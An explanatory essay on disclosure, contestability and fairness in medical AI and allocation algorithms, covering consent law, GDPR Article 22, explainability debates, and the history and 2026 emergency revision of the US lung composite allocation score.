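In a 2020 article in the *Georgetown Law Journal*, the law professor Glenn Cohen concluded that US consent law would rarely make doctors liable for not telling patients that AI had helped them reach a recommendation. Doctors have to explain a treatment's risks, benefits and alternatives, but they do not have to list every textbook or colleague they consulted. Cohen saw possible exceptions if the patient asks, if the AI is especially opaque or has an outsized role in the decision, or if its purpose is to cut costs instead of improving care.

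These exceptions fit many allocation algorithms better than ordinary diagnostic aids. But consent law mainly governs the treating doctor, and it usually doesn't cover an insurer that limits payment or a network that ranks patients.

Michelle Mello and colleagues proposed in *JAMA* in 2025 that the duty to tell patients should depend on how likely an error is to cause physical harm and whether patients could act on the information, such as by choosing a different kind of care. A hospital would then not have to announce every piece of software it uses, and the notices patients did receive would mean more.

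Telling patients about a ranking is useful even when they cannot opt out of it. A patient on a waiting list can use the information to correct a wrong test result, ask for an exception or register at another hospital.

In 2020 the philosophers Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm went further, arguing that patients should have a right to refuse diagnosis and treatment planning by AI. Their reasons include the doctor's role in helping patients act on their own values, the risk of hidden bias, and reasonable worries about what AI will do to healthcare and society. In a separate paper they argued that patients should also be able to contest an AI's diagnosis. To do so, patients would need to know what data the AI used, how it might be biased, how well it performs, and how the work was divided between the AI and the staff.

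A right to refuse the use of AI requires the hospital to keep staff who can do the work without it. The right is most practical when the decision affects only one patient's treatment. If patients could refuse a ranking and still receive an organ, those ranked low would have an obvious reason to refuse.

Some US states have passed specific laws on telling patients about AI, rather than relying on general consent law. Since January 2026, Texas has required healthcare providers to tell patients when AI is used in their care. California requires a notice on clinical messages written by generative AI, unless a licensed professional has reviewed them.

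In a Chinese proposal, Zhang ties the doctor's duty to the system's autonomy, dividing medical AI into four types with a separate duty for each.

| Type of AI | Example | What the doctor would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Software that transcribes medical notes | Mention it as part of the routine, if at all |
| Adviser | A program that assesses brain scans after a stroke | Disclose its role, and explain and record why they accepted or rejected its advice |
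| Collaborator | An intensive-care system that proposes drugs, which a pump gives once the doctor confirms | Explain how the doctor and the AI reach decisions together, and what is uncertain |
| Autonomous system | A surgical robot that works alone within set limits | Get the patient's specific permission in advance, and respect a refusal |

The scale is sensible for treatments that affect one patient, and it would require specific permission for an AI that renews prescriptions before a doctor sees them. But Zhang also links consent to liability. If an autonomous system causes harm while acting within limits that a properly informed patient approved, the patient would bear primary responsibility, and the developer would pay only in proportion to its fault. Patients cannot inspect or control such a system, so this would make consent close to a waiver. The proposal also does little for patients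 whom an algorithm ranks for organs, since refusing permission would not get them one.

### What patients say they want

Surveys suggest that most US adults want to be told when AI is used in their care. In a 2023 survey of 2,021 US adults by Platt and colleagues, about 63% said it was "very true" that being told was important to them, and about 5% said it was not true at all. In December 2022 the Pew Research Center surveyed 11,004 US adults, and 60% said they would be uncomfortable if their healthcare provider relied on AI to diagnose disease and recommend treatments.

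*Patient apprehensions about the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Richardson, Smith and colleagues, 2021) reports on 15 focus groups held with 87 US patients between November 2019 and February 2020. Participants were generally hopeful about AI but wanted to be able to opt out and to dispute or correct its recommendations. Several had found errors in their own medical records and doubted that an AI trained on such records would be reliable. Most thought AI should not act alone, and they expected their doctor to protect them from its mistakes. Some worried that insurers would pay only for treatments that an AI supported.

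The participants were 93% white, and almost half had worked in healthcare or health science. None reported that AI had ever affected their care, so they were imagining how they would feel. Some who say they would refuse AI might accept it to avoid a three-month wait for a doctor, and some who say they would accept it might change their minds after a frightening diagnosis. These results are good evidence that patients want notice and a way to object, but weak evidence of how many would use an opt-out.

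### Legal routes to challenge a result

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that organisations make solely by automated means and that have legal or similarly significant effects. It applies whether the system is an advanced AI or a simple formula. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the decision uses health data, the organisation normally needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. People who face such a decision can generally give their own view, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

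An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve each result. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made that harder in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused somebody a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, which argued that it only supplied a score and the lender made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

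If a European insurer used a tool like nH Predict and told its case managers to keep nursing-home stays within 1% of the prediction, it would struggle to show that the prediction was only a guide. A doctor who examines the patient and often departs from the score would have a much better case. Situations between these two are uncertain because the ruling concerned credit, and the court did not say how often a person must disagree with a score to count as the real decision-maker.

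In a second case, decided in February 2025, a company had refused a customer a mobile-phone contract after an automated credit check. The court said that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of which personal data the system had used and how, and that a complex formula would not be enough. If the company claims the details are a trade secret, a court or regulator has to weigh that claim against the customer's rights.

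The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the UK's version of Article 22. It lets organisations make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement in more cases, as long as they inform people and let them contest the result. But it keeps much of the old restriction for decisions that use health data, so the change matters less for medical treatment than for lending or recruitment.

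In the United States, a patient's rights depend largely on who pays for the care. State Medicaid agencies must normally give at least ten days' written notice before they cut services, explain why and offer a hearing. If the person appeals before the cut takes effect, services usually continue until the decision. In 2016, a federal judge ruled against Arkansas because its notice was inadequate. Medicare Advantage plans usually have to give only two days' notice before they stop paying for a nursing home, and the patient has until noon on the day before payment ends to ask for a fast independent review.

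A right of appeal is also of little use if the notice leaves out the information behind the result. A woman who learns only that her care will fall from 30 hours a week to 20 can say that she needs more. If the notice lists the assessor's answers, she can see that the assessor wrongly recorded that she can dress herself. Kidney patients get no comparable hearing when a transplant programme declines a kidney offered for them, and they could hardly ask for one if they did not know about the offer.

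### Whether an unexplainable model can be fair to the person refused

If nobody can explain how a model reached its result, even a patient with a right to a full account may be unable to get one. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that accuracy matters more than explanation in medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin long before anyone knew how it worked, and they still do not fully understand lithium. They use both drugs because trials show that patients benefit. London argues that doctors should judge AI the same way, by testing it carefully, and that insisting on explanations could lead hospitals to choose less accurate systems.

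Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues (2022), in *“Just” accuracy?*, reply that rationing differs from prescribing a drug such as lithium, which benefits the patient even though nobody fully understands how it works. A patient who is denied a liver because of a model's output may die, and is entitled to know that the reason was not arbitrary. Designers can leave out ethnicity or occupation, but a neural network may infer them from other data without anyone noticing. It is then hard to find out whether the patient was denied the liver for an unacceptable reason, or who should answer for it.

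Suppose 80 of every 100 liver transplant patients would survive for five years if doctors used a model they could explain, and 84 if they used one they could not. Before anyone knew who would fall ill, most people, including those the model would later refuse, would have good reason to prefer the more accurate one. This holds only if the gains and losses are shared fairly. If the model saved the extra four patients by steering livers away from one ethnic group, members of that group would have no reason to agree to it.

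Researchers can test for such patterns without understanding the model's inner workings. They found racial bias in a commercial care-management score mainly by comparing patients' scores with their actual health. Explaining how a model works also doesn't guarantee that people will notice its faults. The UK liver score was understandable, but it ranked cancer patients too low.

Individual patients can also get some protection when no one can explain the model. Staff can show a patient the data they entered, correct any mistakes and run the model again. If the corrected result puts him at the top of the list, he has won his challenge without an explanation. However, he cannot learn from the rerun whether correct but irrelevant facts, such as where he lives, counted against him. To find that out, he has to rely on people who have tested the model on many patients.

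Rueda and colleagues do not rule out unexplainable models altogether. They find such models less troubling when every patient will get a bed and the model only sets the order than when some patients will get nothing. They argue that hospitals should explain why they adopted the model, what they did to prevent bias and which ethical principles guide the allocation. A patient could dispute those explanations even if nobody could trace how the model produced its result.

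Hospitals may sometimes be able to use a model that is both accurate and explainable. For example, the Arbitrator's readable rules nearly matched a complex model on most kidneys. A hospital that wants to use an unexplainable model should therefore first show that the model does better than the best explainable one, and by how much.

When people have to choose between accuracy and explanation in healthcare, many choose accuracy. In 2019, van der Veer and colleagues convened two citizens' juries in England with 36 members in total. Most jurors preferred the more accurate system for matching kidneys to patients, even if it could not provide explanations, but they gave explanation more weight in criminal justice. Rueda and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Nussberger and colleagues in which people also valued both qualities but tended to give up explanation for accuracy when scarce treatment was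 being allocated. The jurors were choosing a policy for everyone, though, and a patient who had just been denied treatment because of a model's output might answer differently.

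## How allocation rules are set, tested and changed

The English jurors gave their views on a hypothetical kidney-matching system, but patients in the United States helped rewrite a real one. The 1984 law behind the national transplant system called for computer matching based on "established medical criteria". But many more patients could benefit from each kidney than can receive it, so medical criteria alone cannot determine who comes first. In Russell Sage Foundation's *RSF Author David G. Robinson Discusses His New Book*, David Robinson, who studied the kidney rule for his book *Voices in the Code*, calls the resulting scores a "moral anesthetic" because they let people make a tragic choice without looking at it directly. He thinks this is sometimes useful, because somebody has to choose.

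In a talk for Data & Society, Robinson noted that OPTN's board, which approves organ allocation rules, must reserve at least a quarter of its seats for transplant candidates, recipients, donors and their families. Patients have no such seats at a company that designs a private model for insurers.

### How the 2014 kidney rule was written

Work on the new kidney allocation rule began in 2003. The old rule often gave young, healthy kidneys to much older patients and older kidneys to young patients, who would probably need another transplant later.

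The first proposal, LYFT (life years from transplant), would have given each kidney to the patient who stood to gain the most years of life. Many doctors liked it because it valued every year equally. In February 2007, hundreds of surgeons, nurses, patients and donors met in Dallas to discuss changing the allocation rule. Clive Grawe, a 54-year-old with an inherited kidney disease that his daughters also had, told them that LYFT would punish him for taking such good care of himself that he didn't need a transplant until later in life.

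The Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients (SRTR), a separate organisation that analyses transplant data, simulated the LYFT proposal. It found that LYFT would have tripled the share of kidneys going to people in their twenties and cut the share going to people over 50 by about half. LYFT would also have penalised people who were in poor health because they had lacked good medical care. The committees rejected the proposal.

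A second proposal, known as 20/80, would have given the best 20% of kidneys to the 20% of patients likely to live longest, and the other 80% to patients within 15 years of the donor's age. The government objected that this would break the Age Discrimination Act, according to Stanford HAI's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020).

The final rule took effect on 4 December 2014. It kept the matching of the best kidneys but dropped age-matching for the rest, which went back to being allocated mostly by waiting time. It also counted waiting time from the start of dialysis instead of from the date a patient joined the list. Under the old rule, a patient who took three years to find a hospital that would list her was three years behind someone who started dialysis on the same day and joined the list at once. Under the new rule, both have the same waiting time. Robinson found that the gap between racial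 groups in the chance of a transplant narrowed greatly afterwards, because patients with less access to healthcare had tended to join the list late.

Public participation helped defeat LYFT, but nobody can say how much Grawe's speech contributed, because the simulation and the wider debate also counted against it. Robinson claims only that the participants, who never reached a consensus, came to accept a compromise they had helped make, partly because ten years of argument had worn them down.

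They also overlooked geography, a large source of unfairness. Robinson read thousands of pages from the debate and found almost nothing about it. SRTR's analysis showed that a patient's donation zone affected the chance of getting a kidney more than any other factor that should not matter. In November 2017 Miriam Holman, a New Yorker who needed a lung, sued over the zones because lungs from a donor just across the river in New Jersey went first to patients in that donor's zone. In less than a week, under pressure from the courts, OPTN replaced the lung zones with circles around the donor's hospital.

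The kidney process may be hard to copy in other parts of healthcare. Dialysis patients spend about 12 hours a week among medical staff, and many of the people involved met face to face for years. Organ donation also depends on public trust, since nobody may buy a kidney. An insurer has less reason to spend a decade persuading the public that its rule is fair.

### Testing a rule on past patients

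The circles created a new problem by ranking a patient 248 nautical miles from the donor ahead of a sicker one at 252, because the first circle ended at 250. OPTN's lung committee designed the composite allocation score to remove that cutoff. The committee asked people involved in lung transplantation how much each goal should count, and their answers helped set some of the weights, such as 15% for the three biological attributes together. It wanted to see likely results before it settled the weights for urgency, survival after transplant and distance.

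In *Expected effect of the lung Composite Allocation Score system* (2022), Valapour, Lehr and colleagues simulated six combinations using patients on the waiting list in 2018 and 2019. For each donor, the computer ranked the compatible patients under the rule being tested and estimated from past data which offers programmes would accept. It also estimated who would die waiting and how long recipients would survive. Chance affects these steps, so the researchers ran each scenario ten times and averaged the results.

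| Rule | Weight on distance | Waiting-list deaths in two years | Median distance from donor (nautical miles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circles, as used at the time | n/a | 435 | 195 |
| Urgency and survival weighted equally | 10% | 260 | 353 |
| Urgency and survival weighted equally | 15% | 269 | 283 |
| Urgency and survival weighted equally | 20% | 280 | 236 |
| Urgency weighted twice as much as survival | 10% | 231 | 345 |
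| Urgency weighted twice as much as survival | 15% | 236 | 288 |
| Urgency weighted twice as much as survival | 20% | 247 | 245 |

Waiting-list deaths were 36 to 47% lower in all six scenarios than under the circles. The number of transplants hardly changed, so almost all the improvement came from giving the same lungs to different people.

The committee chose equal weights for urgency and survival, with 10% for distance. This led to 260 simulated deaths, compared with 231 in the scenario with the fewest deaths, but more lungs went to patients likely to live longest after a transplant. The simulation could estimate the additional deaths but could not show whether the trade-off was justified.

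### What the simulation missed

Valapour and colleagues warned that their results could be used to compare rules with each other, but not to predict what would happen. The score has since had some of the hoped-for effects. According to *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation*, a 2026 review, before-and-after studies found more transplants and fewer waiting-list deaths after the score was introduced in March 2023. Access also appears to have improved for women and short patients.

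However, lungs have travelled further than in the simulation. In November 2025 the lung committee's chair cited a median of 500 nautical miles, compared with the simulated 353. Donors and patients have changed since 2019, which may explain part of the gap.

More seriously, the simulation left out the behaviour of procurement staff. It offered lungs in ranked order, but real staff increasingly skipped patients. According to OPTN (2025), a committee member asked whether anyone could model how a new rule would affect compliance, and an attendee replied that this was not viable because human behaviour is unpredictable.

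Researchers could use past match runs to estimate how much more often staff skip patients when many hospitals appear near the top of the list. But they would have to assume that staff would respond to the new rule as they did to the old one, which is least likely to hold when regulators have just started watching them.

### Why the board gave distance more weight

HRSA argued for changing the lung score partly because out-of-sequence allocation had risen after the score was introduced. Its representative added that compliance had fallen where the score changed allocation most, particularly in the Northeast and Midwest, but not in the West, where allocation had changed little. This regional pattern is stronger evidence than timing alone, because a cause that affected the whole country equally would not produce it.

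The suspected cause was logistical. The score put patients from many distant hospitals at the top of each match run, and staff who had to deal with all those hospitals might take a shortcut. Giving distance more weight would put patients from fewer hospitals near the top.

The committee reviewed its first simulations on 30 October 2025. It could not measure skipping in a simulation, so it looked at indirect signs of complexity: the number of programmes notified, the position at which a programme accepted, the time taken and the distance travelled (OPTN, 2025). The board wanted a proposal by 20 November.

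The committee compared three new curves for turning distance into points. The curve the board eventually adopted, with a weight of 15%, reduced the median number of programmes among the first 25 patients from 16 to 14 and shortened the median journey by about 100 nautical miles. Simulated deaths rose slightly, but within the margin of error.

Two fewer programmes is a small gain, and it may save little time. One member explained that after the first hour, a hospital gets 30 minutes for each of its patients in turn. Working through the top 20 patients could therefore take 11 hours, wherever their hospitals were. Out-of-sequence allocation had also fallen in the previous two months without any change to the score. Members preferred to watch the trend for another three to six months and to introduce other efficiency measures that the board had already approved.

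OPTN (2025) records 12 votes on 17 November for leaving the score unchanged and none for any of the new options. The vice chair then asked which option members would choose if the board insisted on a change. Nine chose the 15% option and three abstained. Critics are right that the committee's advice was unanimous, although the board did use the 15% fallback.

The board adopted the change three days later by 30 votes to 2. Under its emergency resolution, OPTN had up to six months after the change took effect to seek public comment. According to OPTN, board members discussed whether the recent improvement would last once people felt less closely watched. They also considered the effect on lung-style scores for other organs, which HRSA had put on hold. HRSA had directed OPTN to act (OPTN, 2026). HRSA representatives argued that the allocation system had to comply with federal law and that legal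 costs were diverting money from patients.

The worry that the improvement was temporary was reasonable, but it was at least as good a reason to keep monitoring as to make an immediate change. The board had evidence that the new weights would shorten journeys, but no direct evidence that staff would follow the list more closely as a result.

### What the change does to two patients

To make room for the extra five points, OPTN multiplied every other weight by 85/90. Urgency, for example, went from 25 to 23.6111.

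Consider again the candidate expected to live 100 of the next 365 days without a transplant and the one expected to live 300. Their urgency ratings are 39.0% and 3.2%, a difference of about 35.7 percentage points before rounding. If they are otherwise identical, the less urgent candidate overtakes when

distance weight × difference in distance ratings > urgency weight × 0.357.

Under the old weights, the right-hand side was 25 × 0.357, or about 8.9 points. Distance was worth up to 10 points, so the less urgent candidate needed a distance rating at least 89 percentage points higher. Now the right-hand side is about 8.4 points and distance is worth up to 15, so a rating 56 percentage points higher is enough.

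The new curve also makes large differences in ratings much more common. The committee's vice chair said that candidates within 1,000 nautical miles had been getting about 70% of the distance points. Two hospitals within that range could therefore differ by roughly 3 points. Under the new curve, which falls to 25% at 1,000 nautical miles, they can differ by as much as 11.25 points.

For these two patients, most of that increase comes from the change in the curve, though public argument has focused on raising the weight from 10% to 15%. With the old curve, the higher weight would have allowed a difference of only about 4.5 points.

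### The critics' case and what has happened since

The change to the lung allocation score took effect on 7 May 2026. HRSA's *Changes to the Lung Composite Allocation Score (CAS) Now in Effect* lists the change's aims as shorter journeys, simpler logistics and better compliance. According to OPTN, the public comment period opened on 20 May, almost two weeks after hospitals began using the new scores.

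In a February letter, the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) complained that the board had acted without clear public communication, patient engagement or guidance on how the change would work. Seventeen patient organisations signed a further letter in April. According to the Foundation, the International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation, a professional body, said OPTN had not shown with rigorous evidence that the problem existed or that the remedy would work. The Society expected patients with blood group O and those with many antibodies to lose access.

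A study in the journal *CHEST* supports some of those fears. It was done by researchers at Cleveland Clinic and Case Western Reserve University, including Maryam Valapour, who also led the 2022 simulation. The trade magazine RT reports that they analysed 3,917 adult candidates at 61 centres. They counted the compatible donors available to each centre, giving less weight to distant ones. Even before the change, centres in the West had about 30% fewer effective donors than those in the Midwest. The new weights reduced availability in every region and widened the gaps.

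In simulated match runs, 23.9% of the candidates who had ranked in the top ten dropped out of it under the new rule, and blood group O candidates lost the most priority. The rule therefore changes who gets the first offers, but these results don't show how many patients will die, because someone who moves from 9th to 12th may still get a lung a little later.

OPTN's own simulation showed almost no change in how often blood group O patients received a transplant. Both results can be right. Patients with group O make up a large share of the list, so when one of them loses a place to a patient nearer the donor, the nearer patient will often have group O too. The group's transplant rate could stay the same while group O patients far from donors did worse.

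The government has been slow to publish figures that would help settle the dispute. On 5 June a board member asked for data on out-of-sequence allocation, broken down by organ, so that people could judge the lung change. OPTN recorded that the public version of the data was still in development. Another member had noticed that no new comments had appeared on the website since 22 May, and staff found that a page error had hidden them.

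Comments on the emergency change closed on 3 July. Most of the responses published by OPTN were critical, including an objection submitted that day by the University of Minnesota's lung transplant programme. The board is supposed to vote again before the change can become permanent. Its agenda for 20 August lists no such vote (OPTN, 2026), and as of early December there is no public sign that one has taken place. The change expires in May 2027 unless the board adopts or replaces it.

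### Ways to study a rule in use

HRSA's representative told the lung committee that data on the effect of a change would be available after about two months. That may be enough to detect a large fall in skipping, but not a small rise in deaths. In the 2022 simulation, raising the distance weight from 10% to 15% added nine deaths to a two-year total of 260. Chance alone would typically move such a total by about 16, the square root of 260. The real effect could be larger because the new curve is steeper, but even a serious harm could go undetected for years. An SRTR representative said that patients who wait longer may also reach surgery in worse condition, which a count of waiting-list deaths would miss.

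Researchers have several ways to study a system that is already in use, and each can miss something important.

| Method | Example | Strength | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before-and-after comparison | The lung score introduced in 2023 | Covers real patients and staff under the actual rule | Cannot separate the rule from other changes made at the same time |
| Randomised trial | Computer-set doses of anticoagulants | Separates the program's effect from other causes | Usually too small or short to reveal rare harms |
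| Outside audit | The care-management score that predicted cost | Can find a bias spread thinly over thousands of patients | Misses whatever the records leave out |
| Court disclosure | The Arkansas and Idaho care formulas | Can force an agency to reveal faults it kept secret | Starts only after somebody has been harmed and found a lawyer |
| Staged pilot | Utah's AI prescribing, with less review at each stage | Limits the number of patients exposed to early mistakes | Success under full review may not continue once review is reduced |

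Before-and-after comparisons are hard to interpret when other things change at the same time, as they did with the lung score. *Impact of the Composite Allocation Score* compares patients listed in the year before 9 March 2023 with those listed in the nearly 19 months after it. But OPTN also changed the points for blood group during 2023, so the later period covers more than one version of the score. Procurement staff were also changing their habits.

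Researchers could have tested the distance weight in a randomised trial. For each donor, the computer would have chosen at random between the old weights and the new ones, and researchers would have compared how often staff skipped patients under each. By a standard calculation, the trial would have needed about 2,000 match runs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in that rate from 15% to 12%.

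A trial that randomly assigned each lung to one of two sets of weights would answer the question the simulations left open. It would be less useful for measuring the effect on deaths, because every patient would be competing under both sets. Patients would also have to be told that chance had decided which rule applied to a particular lung. The trial would produce an answer sooner than applying one untested rule to everybody, though it may sound worse.

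### Which records evaluators need

All of these methods depend on what staff record. At a minimum, an evaluator needs the data that went into the algorithm, the version of the rule in force, the output, and what staff did next. The record should also include times and preserve earlier entries. In the final match-run file, later entries replace earlier ones.

Staff who override the algorithm need to record a specific reason when they make the decision, and they need space to describe problems the designers did not expect. Evaluators should also review cases where staff followed the algorithm's output. If they study only overrides, they can learn whether staff were right to intervene, but not how often staff should have intervened and didn't.

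The outcomes of people who were refused or passed over are the hardest to obtain. If a care formula turns down 200 of 1,000 applicants and researchers follow only the 800 who received care, their results will be the same whether 2 or 60 of the people turned down ended up in hospital.

The lung committee faced this gap in November 2025. HRSA's representative said that out-of-sequence allocation had affected about 90% of patients on the waiting list. A member replied that the committee did not know whether being skipped made a patient more likely to die or to leave the list, and asked for data. To answer that question, researchers would have to follow skipped patients and compare them with equally ill patients who had received their offers in turn. The committee had to vote that evening without the answer, which it needed to weigh the harm of skipping patients against the harm of changing the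 score.
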